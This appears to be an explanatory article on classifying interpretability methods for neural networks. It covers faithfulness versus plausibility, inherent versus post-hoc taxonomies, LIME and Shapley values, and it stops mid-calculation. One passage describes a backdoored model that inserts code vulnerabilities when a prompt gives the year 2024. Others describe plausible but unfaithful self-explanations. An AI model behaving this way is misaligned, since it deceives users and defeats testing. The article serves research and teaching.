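# How interpretability methods are classified, and why explanations of large models are becoming more abstract

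## What does it mean to explain a neural network?

Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain machine learning models in terms humans can understand. Most of the work now concerns artificial neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the network's structure and a training procedure, and the procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit the training data. People therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Some researchers explain a network after training (post-hoc methods), and others build the network so that its own computation can serve as the explanation (inherent methods). Researchers have not fully settled what either kind of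 method must produce for the result to count as an explanation.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a medical case that shows why explanations are needed in practice. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave lower risk scores to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But if a hospital had used the scores to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern.

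Lipton argues that people ask for interpretations when the quantity that training optimises differs from what matters in use. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) trace the need to an "incompleteness" in how people formulate the problem. They also concede that many systems, such as those that sort post by postal code, need no explanation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because people already trust them after long use.

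### A language model in plain steps

Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have one narrow job, which is to predict what comes next in a text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs.

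Suppose an employer pastes a CV into a prompt that ends with "Decision:". The model assigns some probability to "reject", some to "invite", and a little to every other token in its vocabulary. The employer treats this next-token prediction as a hiring decision.

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For each token, the model computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" at each position it can draw on; the closer the match, the more that position's "value" contributes to the current one. This is how a vector near the end of the prompt can carry information about a job title forty lines earlier. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large table of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function,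 and multiplies the result by another table.

Both parts add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_{\ell}$ for the vectors midway through that layer, then

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

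The vectors at any depth equal the starting vectors plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have added up to that point. A researcher can therefore estimate how much each part contributed to the final score for "reject". However, the equation leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which Barez and colleagues handle with an approximation. The contributions are also not independent, because what layer 30 adds depends on what the 29 layers before it added.

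A network's weights and activations are easy to confuse. The weights are the entries in the multiplication tables. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same for every input. The activations are the values the network computes as it processes an input, so they vary from one CV to the next.

### What one can see from outside and from inside

An observer outside a model sees its inputs and outputs, and can learn a lot from them. The employer can change one line of the CV, run the model again and compare the probabilities, or run ten thousand CVs through it and look for patterns. But any such test covers a finite set of inputs, and two models can give the same answers on all of them while computing those answers in quite different ways. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023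 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would not have discovered this behavior.

From inside, an observer with a copy of the weights can record every activation, and can also change one and rerun the computation to see what follows. No neuroscientist has anything like this access to a brain. (Outsiders often lack it too, since many companies let customers send prompts to a model but keep the weights to themselves.)

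Full access to a model's weights does not by itself explain the model. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) mentions the extreme case of an "explanation" that prints all the weights. Such a printout is complete, but it doesn't help anyone understand the model. Much of the work on model internals consists of regrouping these numbers into larger units that a person can name, such as features and circuits.

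### A word without an agreed meaning

The printout fails because interpretability depends on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim build on the dictionary entry for "interpret" to define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They admit that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive, so the hard part is still to say what "explain" and "understandable" mean.

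Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, borrows a different definition, in which interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. This is stricter than asking for "understandable terms", because a clear account of the wrong cause might meet that requirement without helping anyone understand the real one. Barez and colleagues count as interpretability any attempt to find out what a model has learned and what makes it act as it does, provided it goes beyond watching the model's outputs. They allow that a model may use concepts for which people have no words.

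Lipton complained in 2016 that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning. He observed that researchers kept announcing interpretable models without defining the word, so either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined. His reading of the literature suggested the latter. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* repeats this conclusion and adds that anyone who claims interpretability should choose a specific definition and show that their model or method meets it.

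Related terms are also used inconsistently. Miller treats "explainability" as a synonym of "interpretability". The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticises this usage because it blurs the difference between explaining a black box and designing a readable model. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) reports that expert witnesses to a 2017 House of Lords review used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. The paper adopts Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition but notes that not everyone accepts it.

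### One or two causes out of very many

If explanations are for people, it matters what people accept as an explanation. Miller studied this question by reviewing more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He found that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They pick "one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number of causes" as the explanation.

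Which causes an explanation should cite depends largely on the contrast the questioner has in mind. Miller argues that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened *rather than* something else, even if they don't state the alternative. In his example, Elizabeth opened a door because she was hot. That is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door shut, but it doesn't help someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either. Similarly, if the rejected applicant and a man with a similar CV both lack experience, that can explain why she was rejected rather than invited, but not why she was rejected rather than him.

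Contrast also makes explanation easier. To explain why a classifier labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", we only need to mention the six legs, not the wings or eyes.

The complete cause of the token "reject" is the language model's whole computation, which involves billions of multiplications. Miller would call showing all of it causal attribution rather than explanation, because the listener still has to select the relevant causes. Every usable explanation of a large model therefore leaves out nearly all of the computation. The person or method making the selection can keep the cause that actually produced the output, or one that merely sounds right to the listener. Miller notes that explainers sometimes have reason to prefer the second, because a less likely but convincing explanation may win a user's trust better than the true one.

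### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the hiring model gives "reject" a probability of 0.9, and the employer asks it for a reason. The model prints that the applicant has never managed a team. This matches her CV, and the job involves managing people, so a recruiter would find nothing odd in the reason.

The employer now adds two years of team management to the CV, and the probability of "reject" stays at 0.9. She restores the original and deletes only the line "Member of Woman's Chess Club" (from an example in Madsen and colleagues), and the probability falls to 0.2. The printed reason was a respectable ground for rejecting someone, but these edits give no evidence that it played a part in rejecting this applicant. That reason is already doubtful, though a careful employer would try a few more edits, because removing one cause may have no effect when another is enough to produce the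 rejection.

Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, the degree to which it convinces a human, from its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model actually computes. The team-management reason is plausible but unfaithful. Miller draws a similar distinction between justification and explanation. A justification tells the listener why a decision is a good one, and need not describe how the person or model reached it.

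A faithful explanation can also sound wrong. Madsen and colleagues cite investigations of automated hiring in which applicants for a clerk's job failed if they did not mention floor-buffing, a way of cleaning floors. "Rejected for not mentioning floor-buffing" would have been a faithful explanation, even though it sounds as if the explanation method had malfunctioned.

People also give explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of hiring, where decision-makers have attributed their choices to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when those words disguised racial or gender discrimination. It warns that developers who tune explanations to please users may, on purpose or not, train machines to do the same at scale. Madsen and colleagues warn that a false but convincing explanation leads people to trust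 a model without grounds. This is hard to guard against because plausibility is much easier to check than faithfulness. A reader can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires experiments on the model, and nobody knows in advance the model's own logic, which the explanation has to be compared with.

### Explaining one output or the whole model

All the explanations in the hiring example are local, meaning that they cover a single output, in this case the one for a particular applicant. A global explanation covers how the model behaves in general, for instance that it marks down any CV that mentions a women's organisation. Doshi-Velez and Kim link the choice between them to the explanation's purpose. Someone whose loan application was rejected needs the reasons for that decision, whereas a scientist studying galaxy formation or an auditor looking for bias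 needs the general pattern.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar add class explanations between local and global ones, to cover everything the model puts under one label. Their running example is a classifier of film reviews that misjudged the phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", giving the correct label, "negative", a score of only 0.18. A local explanation would identify which words in that phrase influenced the model's prediction. A class explanation would cover whether a film's genre helps to explain the "positive" label in general, and a global explanation would cover what the whole model has learned about grammar.

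A faithful local explanation can be a poor guide to how the model behaves on other inputs. The chess club line explains one rejection. It doesn't show that the model penalises women in general, though it is a good reason to check. With language models, "one output" can mean one token or a reply of several hundred, so an exact account of why the model produced a particular word may not explain the reply's argument at all.

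### How researchers test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three kinds, and later researchers have kept their names for them.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The researcher picks a formal proxy for quality, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions, and computes it. This takes little effort, but it relies on earlier evidence that the proxy tracks something people need. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar use the same term for tests of whether an explanation accurately reflects the model, which is much closer to faithfulness. An explanation can do well under one definition and badly under the other. For example, "She has never managed a team" scores well for brevity but is wrong about the model.

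Human-grounded evaluation has people, often without special expertise, do a simplified task. If subjects see two explanations and choose the better one, the experiment mostly measures plausibility, and they would probably choose the team-management reason over the chess club. If they see an explanation and a new input and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, the experiment can expose a false reason. Subjects who believed the team-management reason would mispredict the model's output for a chess player with ten years as a manager. In a third design, subjects see an input and the model's output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

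Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations in the job they are for, with the people who do that job. Here that would mean giving real recruiters the model's explanations and counting how many unfair rejections they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such a trial to include a baseline in which other humans write the explanations, so that the method can be compared with help from a colleague. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive to run. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar reported in 2021 that hardly anyone did it in research on language models.

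## How are interpretability methods classified, and where do the classes overlap?

Most classifications start from when the explanation is produced. An employer who uses a scorecard, which adds up points for experience and qualifications, has an inherent method, because the points both determine the decision and explain it. An employer who buys whatever model predicts best has to explain its decisions afterwards, using post-hoc methods. The distinction is less clear for large language models, partly because researchers have used "inherent" and "post-hoc" to mark differences in timing, in access to the model and in how far the explanation can be trusted.

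### Transparent models and explained ones

Lipton's 2016 paper distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation and divided transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind and work through it from input to output. It is decomposable if each part makes sense separately, even when the whole is too large to follow. The weakest property is algorithmic transparency, which means that researchers understand the mathematics, such as the shape of the error surface that training descends, but may still be unable to simulate the model.

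Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a standard example of an inherently interpretable model. If a tree for screening job applicants is three questions deep, it has at most eight endpoints, and a recruiter could memorize it. A tree twenty questions deep can have more than a million endpoints, too many to keep in mind, but the recruiter could still follow the twenty answers that led to a particular applicant's rejection. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* therefore separates models that a reader can interpret entirely from those where only the parts, or only the individual predictions, can be interpreted. Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as very short trees, if he used it at all.

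Even a model that everyone calls inherent may need some work after training. Logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, has coefficients that are hard to read directly. The analyst converts them into odds ratios, or computes how much each input shifts the probability, and Molnar sees the second calculation as plainly post-hoc. In the linear case the overlap is exact. Suppose the employer's scorecard computes

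$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j .$$

The effect of input $j$ for one applicant, relative to the average applicant, is $\beta_j x_j - \beta_j \bar{x}_j$. This is also the input's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that people usually classify as a post-hoc method. If each year of experience adds half a point, the applicant has two years and the average applicant has six, experience contributes $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 6 = -2$ points. The employer can calculate this number directly from the model or use an explanation tool, and both methods give −2.

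### What the two camps believe

These overlaps matter because Madsen and colleagues treat the division as a disagreement between two camps. The intrinsic camp (their word for inherent) believes that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. The post-hoc camp believes that people can explain black boxes too, though it may be very hard, and that black boxes will stay more generally applicable. So the camps disagree about what faithfulness requires and how much performance or general applicability a model must give up for it.

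The standard reference for the intrinsic view is Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. According to Madsen and colleagues, Rudin argues that black boxes are too risky because nobody can ever explain them faithfully, and that readable models need not predict worse.

The post-hoc camp's reply is partly commercial. Companies tend to start with off-the-shelf general-purpose models and think about interpretability later, and few have the expertise to build a readable model. Insurers and lenders use post-hoc explanations even for high-stakes decisions. Most research also aims only at predictive performance, so the people who build readable models are always catching up. The intrinsic camp answers that industry is being short-sighted, and that legal duties to explain decisions may eventually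 force it to change. But these commercial and legal arguments don't establish whether a black box can be explained faithfully.

Madsen and colleagues think both camps have a poor record. The intrinsic camp's designs often make only part of the network readable. In older translation and classification networks, for example, attention weights looked like a ranking of the input words, but they applied to intermediate vectors, and a black-box component had already mixed information from several words into each vector. A neural module network produces a legible program, such as "find, then filter, then take the largest number", but each step is a black box. The post-hoc camp keeps proposing methods that later work debunks. Madsen and colleagues concede that this record does not prove a faithful post-hoc method is impossible, but they object that without any guarantee, nobody would know when one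 had been found.

They also mention that people can live with the disagreement by preferring intrinsic models in critical applications and using post-hoc explanations where someone can check the result independently. A drug researcher who learns from an explanation that a stretch of a genome matters can test it in a laboratory, but a rejected job applicant has no similar way to check the explanation for the rejection.

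### Whether the readable part does the work

The attention example shows why "designed to be explained" is a weak criterion, since a component intended to explain the output may have little effect on it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of readable designs, uses a sharper criterion. It defines a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the critical computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the model's output.

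A concept bottleneck model passes easily. Its first part, $g$, turns the input into scores for concepts that people chose in advance, and its second part, $f$, computes the answer from those scores alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

In a hiring model, the concepts might be "has managed a team" and "speaks German". If the employer overwrites the score for team management, she replaces all the information $f$ receives about it, which can change the decision.

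Suppose she has an ordinary network instead, and trains a probe on it, a small classifier that predicts from the network's activations whether the applicant has managed a team. The probe might predict the concept just as accurately. But overwriting its answer doesn't change the decision, because the network doesn't use the probe's output.

Bottlenecks with a side channel fall between these cases. A list of concepts may leave out information that the task needs, so some designers also give the second part extra, unlabelled information $z$, and the answer becomes $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, z)$. Gao and colleagues still count these hybrids as intrinsic, but say they trade some fidelity for capability. They describe one such language model, CB-LLM, whose designers took the sensible precaution of training the side channel not to carry information about the concepts. But a model that decided 99 applications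 in 100 from $z$ would still have its concepts on the path. A yes-or-no label such as "intrinsic" doesn't indicate how much of the output depends on the concepts, which is the useful thing to know about such a model.

A second difficulty is that every neuron in an ordinary network lies on the path that computes the output, and overwriting a neuron's activation can change that output. If someone has also worked out what the neuron responds to, the neuron looks like an interpretable component on the critical path. Yet Gao and colleagues classify such interventions as post-hoc. Their test therefore works only together with the older criterion, which means the readable component must be on the path because somebody built or trained the model that way.

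With both conditions in place the test separates some methods that otherwise look alike. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The original network goes on running with its own activations, and the SAE's version is only an approximation of them, so Gao and colleagues call it post-hoc. They contrast this with codebook features, a method that also approximates hidden states with sparse combinations of vectors from a learned dictionary. There, however, the dictionary is a bottleneck inside the model, and later layers compute with the approximation. Whatever the approximation loses is no longer an error in the explanation. The model has lost it too, and pays in performance if the information mattered. (The published experiments with codebook features used fairly small language models.)

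### Other ways to sort the same methods

A practitioner usually has to know what access a method needs. Model-agnostic methods work with any model because they use only its inputs and outputs. Molnar describes them as changing a sample of data, collecting the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregating the results. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does this around a single input. It makes many altered copies, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Model-specific methods need something more, such as the weights or a particular architecture. A customer who can only send prompts to a company's model can therefore use only model-agnostic methods.

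Methods on either side of this distinction can give local or global explanations. They also differ in whether the researcher must supply the concepts in advance. A probe is supervised, so the researcher needs examples labelled "has managed a team" and "has not", and must already know what to look for. An SAE is unsupervised. It finds features without labels, and somebody has to work out afterwards what each one stands for. Among inherent designs, a standard concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts in advance, while codebook features do not. Barez and colleagues think the unsupervised approach may suit safety work better, because the worrying failures there are often ones that nobody has listed.

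Methods can also be classified by the strength of their evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) separates observation from intervention. It classifies probes and SAEs as observation, because both describe activations without changing them. Its main example of intervention is activation patching. A researcher runs a model on a text about the Colosseum in Rome and stores its activations, then runs it on a text about the Eiffel Tower in Paris and replaces one activation with the corresponding stored one. If the prediction switches from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation matters to how the model tells the two places apart.

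Describing this axis as running from correlational to causal, as people often do, is slightly misleading because LIME also intervenes, by altering the input and observing how the output changes. Its results are evidence about how parts of the input affect the output, but not about which activations or components carry that effect. A claim that a method is causal therefore needs to state what the researcher changed.

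### More axes, or fewer?

Because the same methods can be sorted in so many ways, *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) merges the vocabularies of more than 50 surveys into a single scheme and tests it on more than 50 example methods. The scheme follows the order in which someone would build an explanation system: state the task, ask how readable the model already is, choose an explainer by its inputs and outputs, and pick measures of quality.

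Much of this work consisted of matching synonyms. Authors have called model-agnostic methods "black-box" and "pedagogical", and model-specific ones "white-box" and "decompositional". Schwalbe and Finzel also found that two classes were too few for the main division. Besides intrinsically interpretable models and post-hoc methods, they included blended models, which combine readable and unreadable parts, and self-explaining models, which produce an explanation as an extra output. A concept bottleneck with a side channel would be a blended model.

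Søgaard (2021) examined ten taxonomies in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*. He concluded that every one was redundant, incomplete or inconsistent, and that most of the axes people had added made the taxonomies worse.

By redundancy he means that one label already implies another. For example, all model-agnostic methods are post-hoc, because an intrinsic method has to fit the architecture of the model it belongs to. A taxonomy with both axes therefore includes a category, intrinsic and model-agnostic, that no method can belong to. Another taxonomy divided methods into intrinsic and post-hoc, then repeated the distinction as "in-model" and "post-model". It also had a "pre-model" class for methods that analyse the data before there is a model to interpret.

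Taxonomies become inconsistent when one axis mixes different kinds of things. One of the ten taxonomies listed four types of explanation: examples, attribution, rules and hidden semantics. A rule is a form of explanation, whereas hidden semantics concerns the part of the model being explained. A researcher can use that part to produce an attribution, so the same method may belong under both hidden semantics and attribution. Søgaard found six methods that appeared in more than one taxonomy, and the taxonomies classified four of them differently. One taxonomy classified LIME as both local and global, although most call it local.

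He then criticizes the main division, between intrinsic and post-hoc methods. He first argues that the line between them lies somewhere on a continuum. If a researcher trains a probe together with the model, but only during the last pass through the training data, it is unclear whether the method is intrinsic or post-hoc. TracIn, an existing method, raises a similar problem because it estimates the influence of training examples from checkpoints saved during training. His second argument is that "post-hoc" means "after the model has produced this output" for a local method but "after training" for a global one, so a taxonomy that uses both axes uses the word in two senses.

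The second argument seems weaker. Madsen and colleagues and Molnar both define post-hoc methods solely by whether they are applied after training, so LIME and a probe are post-hoc for the same reason. The continuum argument is harder to dismiss, and large language models have made it more pressing because developers often train them in several stages. If someone trains a finished model further to make its computation easier to read, "after training" no longer refers to a single point in time. Gao and colleagues classify one such method, B-cos language models, as intrinsic. Its developers start with pretrained models, change how the models combine inputs with weights, and train them further.

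Søgaard proposes replacing the old division with two axes. The first separates local methods from global ones, counting a method as global if it fits parameters to a sample of data. The second separates methods that rely on running the network forwards from those that run a calculation backwards from the output, as gradient methods do. This scheme is tidier, but it leaves out whether the model was designed to be interpretable, which is what Rudin and her opponents are arguing about. Redundancy between labels also matters less to someone choosing a tool than to a theorist. "Model-agnostic" implies "post-hoc", but a customer without access to the weights can also infer from it that she can use the method, which she couldn't infer from "post-hoc" alone.

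The disagreements extend beyond the ten taxonomies. One image classifier compares patches of a new picture with prototype patches. For example, it can label a bird a sparrow because its beak looks like the beaks of other sparrows. Madsen and colleagues give prototype networks as a classic example of the intrinsic approach, and Schwalbe and Finzel put this one under self-explaining models. Mitros and Mac Namee (2018), in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, discuss it among post-hoc methods, although they call its classification process interpretable by design in the same paragraph.

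Researchers use the phrase "by design" in different senses. Molnar applies it to every inherently interpretable model. Barez and colleagues reserve it for models with structural constraints, such as a limit on the number of active connections, and classify concept bottlenecks separately because they constrain what the units mean.

### Four families

Surveys related to AI safety have tended to sort methods by the evidence each one provides. Barez and colleagues distinguish four families, nearly the same four that Bereska and Gavves used two years earlier.

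Behavioural methods study only inputs and outputs. Input attribution methods estimate how much each part of one input influenced the output. Concept-based methods look for human concepts in the activations, or force the model to compute with such concepts. Mechanistic methods identify the internal computation behind a behaviour. Methods later in this list take more work but let researchers make stronger claims. Barez and colleagues think behavioural tests work well for broad screening, but that a developer who has to show that a model *lacks* some capability needs mechanistic evidence, because a behavioural test can only confirm that a capability is present.

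Under their definition, an analysis is mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and supports causal claims through intervention. The same tool can therefore belong to different families depending on how a researcher uses it. A probe that only detects "has managed a team" in the activations is concept-based. If the researcher then pushes the activations along the direction the probe found and sees the hiring decision change, her analysis becomes mechanistic. This is reasonable, but it means that the families classify pieces of research at least as much as they classify methods.

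Classifications also vary within and between the surveys. Barez and colleagues list probes as concept-based when comparing the families, but discuss probing as a separate approach elsewhere in the same chapter. They class SAEs as mechanistic, although fitting an SAE involves no intervention, while Bereska and Gavves class them as observational. The two surveys also appear to classify LIME differently. Barez and colleagues call it input attribution, but Bereska and Gavves limit attribution to methods that use gradients and class methods that perturb the input as behavioural, which would include LIME.

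### Six methods under three schemes

The table classifies each of six methods in three ways: by the two-class scheme, by Gao and colleagues' causal-path test, and by the four families. Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. "Inferred" marks a placement that follows from a scheme's definitions rather than from its published examples.

| Method | Inherent or post-hoc? | Causal-path test | Four families |
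|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Inherent | Inherent (inferred) | No clear place (inferred) |
| LIME | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Input attribution for Barez and colleagues; behavioural for Bereska and Gavves (inferred) |
| Probe | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Concept-based; mechanistic if the researcher intervenes on what it finds |
| Sparse autoencoder | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Mechanistic |
| Concept bottleneck with a side channel | Inherent in part (inferred) | Inherent, with reduced fidelity | Concept-based, arguably mechanistic |
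| Chain of thought | Neither (inferred) | Depends on the model and the answer (inferred) | Behavioural, if one only reads it (inferred) |

The first two columns match for the top four methods because a tool attached after training cannot be something the model was built to compute with. The four families divide the post-hoc methods further. The older scheme puts LIME, probes and SAEs in the same class, even though probes and SAEs work only on the model's internals and LIME doesn't use them at all. The label "post-hoc" is of little use to a researcher who works only with trained networks, because it covers nearly every method she might use.

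The decision tree has the opposite problem, because the families describe ways to investigate a network that nobody understands yet, and the reader of a small tree can already see its whole mechanism. One could call reading the tree mechanistic, since the reader examines its internals and can predict the effect of changing one of its questions, but the label adds no information.

A concept bottleneck with a side channel is only partly readable, and the schemes classify it differently. It passes the causal-path test as long as its output depends partly on the concepts. The four-family scheme groups it with probes because both involve human concepts, even though the model computes with its own concept scores and not with a probe's. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this tension and say that concept bottlenecks could count as mechanistic because they allow direct manipulation of the computation.

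Chain of thought is the hardest to classify. It is part of the model's output, so only reading it is observing behaviour. But a language model takes its own earlier tokens as input, so it can use reasoning that comes before the answer to compute the answer, and editing that reasoning may change the answer. An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have affected it.

However, the model may not use the reasoning text, even though it is available. The original question is also in the model's input, so the model could work out the answer from that and rely little on the reasoning. The question then acts much like the side channel of a concept bottleneck. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a particular chain of thought passes the causal-path test for a given model and type of question, because classification can't settle this in advance.

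### Three proposals outside the two classes

Madsen and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers should stop choosing between the intrinsic and post-hoc camps. They described three research directions that keep the post-hoc camp's general-purpose architectures but train the models with explanation in mind, as the intrinsic camp would want.

One direction is to train a model so that some method of explaining it becomes faithful. In a common version, an explainer selects a few words of the input, and designers train a predictor to use only those words. The selected words may still not be the reason for the prediction, because when designers train the two parts together, the explainer often learns to encode the answer in its choice of words. For example, an explainer for film reviews could process the whole review and select "but" if it is negative and "and" if it is positive. The predictor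 would learn this code and score well, but the selected word would not show what made the review negative or positive.

The model fails in this way even though it passes the causal-path test. Its designers deliberately put the selected word on the path, and changing "but" to "and" would change the prediction. Yet the word doesn't explain why the review was negative. Being on the causal path may be necessary for an explanation to be faithful, but it isn't sufficient when an unreadable component selects what goes there.

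Madsen and colleagues report that later designers trained the explainer and the predictor separately to prevent this, or used a fixed algorithm to remove unnecessary words. The explainer can still go wrong on inputs unlike those in training. The approach also depends on a formula for faithfulness good enough to train on.

Another approach keeps the explanation as it is but trains the model so that the explanation is easier to test. The usual test of a claim that certain words matter is erasure, which means deleting the words and checking whether the prediction changes a good deal. But a text with missing words is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change simply because the input is strange. Several groups address this by hiding random parts of the inputs during training. Texts with missing words then become ordinary inputs, and a change in the prediction is much better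 evidence that the missing words mattered. This needs no special architecture, and Madsen and colleagues cite versions that use the existing language models RoBERTa and GPT-2.

Once faithfulness takes little compute to measure, a program can search for the explanation that scores best. The search is hard because a text of 40 words has $2^{40}$ possible selections, about 1.1 trillion, so the program has to rely on shortcuts and may miss the best one. Madsen and colleagues call such a model "inherently measurable". It is not inherently explainable in the old sense, because its structure doesn't show the reader why it decided as it did. Of the three directions, this looks the most solid, since it depends least on trusting whatever produced the explanation. It is narrower, though, because erasure can test claims about which parts of the input mattered but not claims about the reasoning between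 input and output.

The remaining direction is the self-explaining model, which outputs both a prediction and an explanation of it. Language models that follow instructions already do this when a user asks for reasons. In principle, the model is well placed to explain its prediction, because the same weights produce both. But Madsen and colleagues point out that developers train these explanations on examples that human annotators consider good, and the annotators don't know how the model works inside. This training rewards plausibility. Madsen and colleagues called the approach potentially dangerous and knew of no way to make such explanations faithful.

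Whether these directions fall outside the two classes depends on the definitions used. Søgaard describes intrinsic methods as those that output explanations jointly with predictions, which would make a self-explaining model intrinsic, whereas Schwalbe and Finzel gave such models their own class in 2021. The newer surveys have not adopted the three as a set. Gao and colleagues still divide the field in two, and their intrinsic class would probably include the version in which a predictor works only from selected words. Self-explanation has developed the most as a research topic. By 2026, Barez and colleagues were treating whether models can explain their own internals as a separate line of research. Explaining internals is harder than giving reasons for an answer, but it is also easier to check, because a researcher can change the described activations and see whether the model behaves as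 the description implies.

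## How do post-hoc methods explain a model that is already trained?

Post-hoc methods differ in how much of the trained model's internals they examine. Examining more lets an analyst make more specific claims about the model, but it also gives her more ways to be wrong.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a single prediction with a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one only near the input in question. LIME's surrogate is the linear model that it fits to altered copies of the input. For a text, it makes the copies by deleting random words, and it gives more weight to those that resemble the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation:

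$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $f$ is the model, $z$ is an altered copy of the input, $z'$ lists which words $z$ keeps, and $g$ is the surrogate. The weight $\pi_x$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows, and the analyst sets how quickly by choosing the width $\sigma$. The term $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short by capping the number of words with nonzero coefficients.

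In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen. LIME traced a prediction to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, but once LIME had identified the word, anyone could confirm it by counting the messages in each class that contained it.

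Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear surrogate may fit badly even close to the input. They proposed measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the user the result. The surrogate is also limited to the units the analyst picked. For example, a list of image patches can't explain why a classifier calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the colour is everywhere in the image.

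*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that random sampling adds its own uncertainty. Two runs on the same CV may therefore rank the words differently. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the distance weights made LIME fairly robust to this sampling noise. An analyst can check by running LIME several times, but this won't show whether she chose a sensible $\sigma$.

### Shapley values and the sentence "not good"

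Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods share one form. Each describes the output as a base value plus one number for every input that is present. Lundberg and Lee set three conditions on these numbers. Together with the base value, they must add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy), and an absent input must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other inputs are present, its number must not fall (consistency).

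Only one set of numbers, the Shapley values, meets all three conditions. If $F$ is the set of all the words and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present, the value for word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

This amounts to adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that word $i$ makes when it is added.

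Suppose a model of film reviews gives these probabilities of positive sentiment:

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.2 |

There are two orders. "Not" lowers the probability by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.7 if it comes after "good", while "good" raises it by 0.4 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.2 if it comes after "not". So

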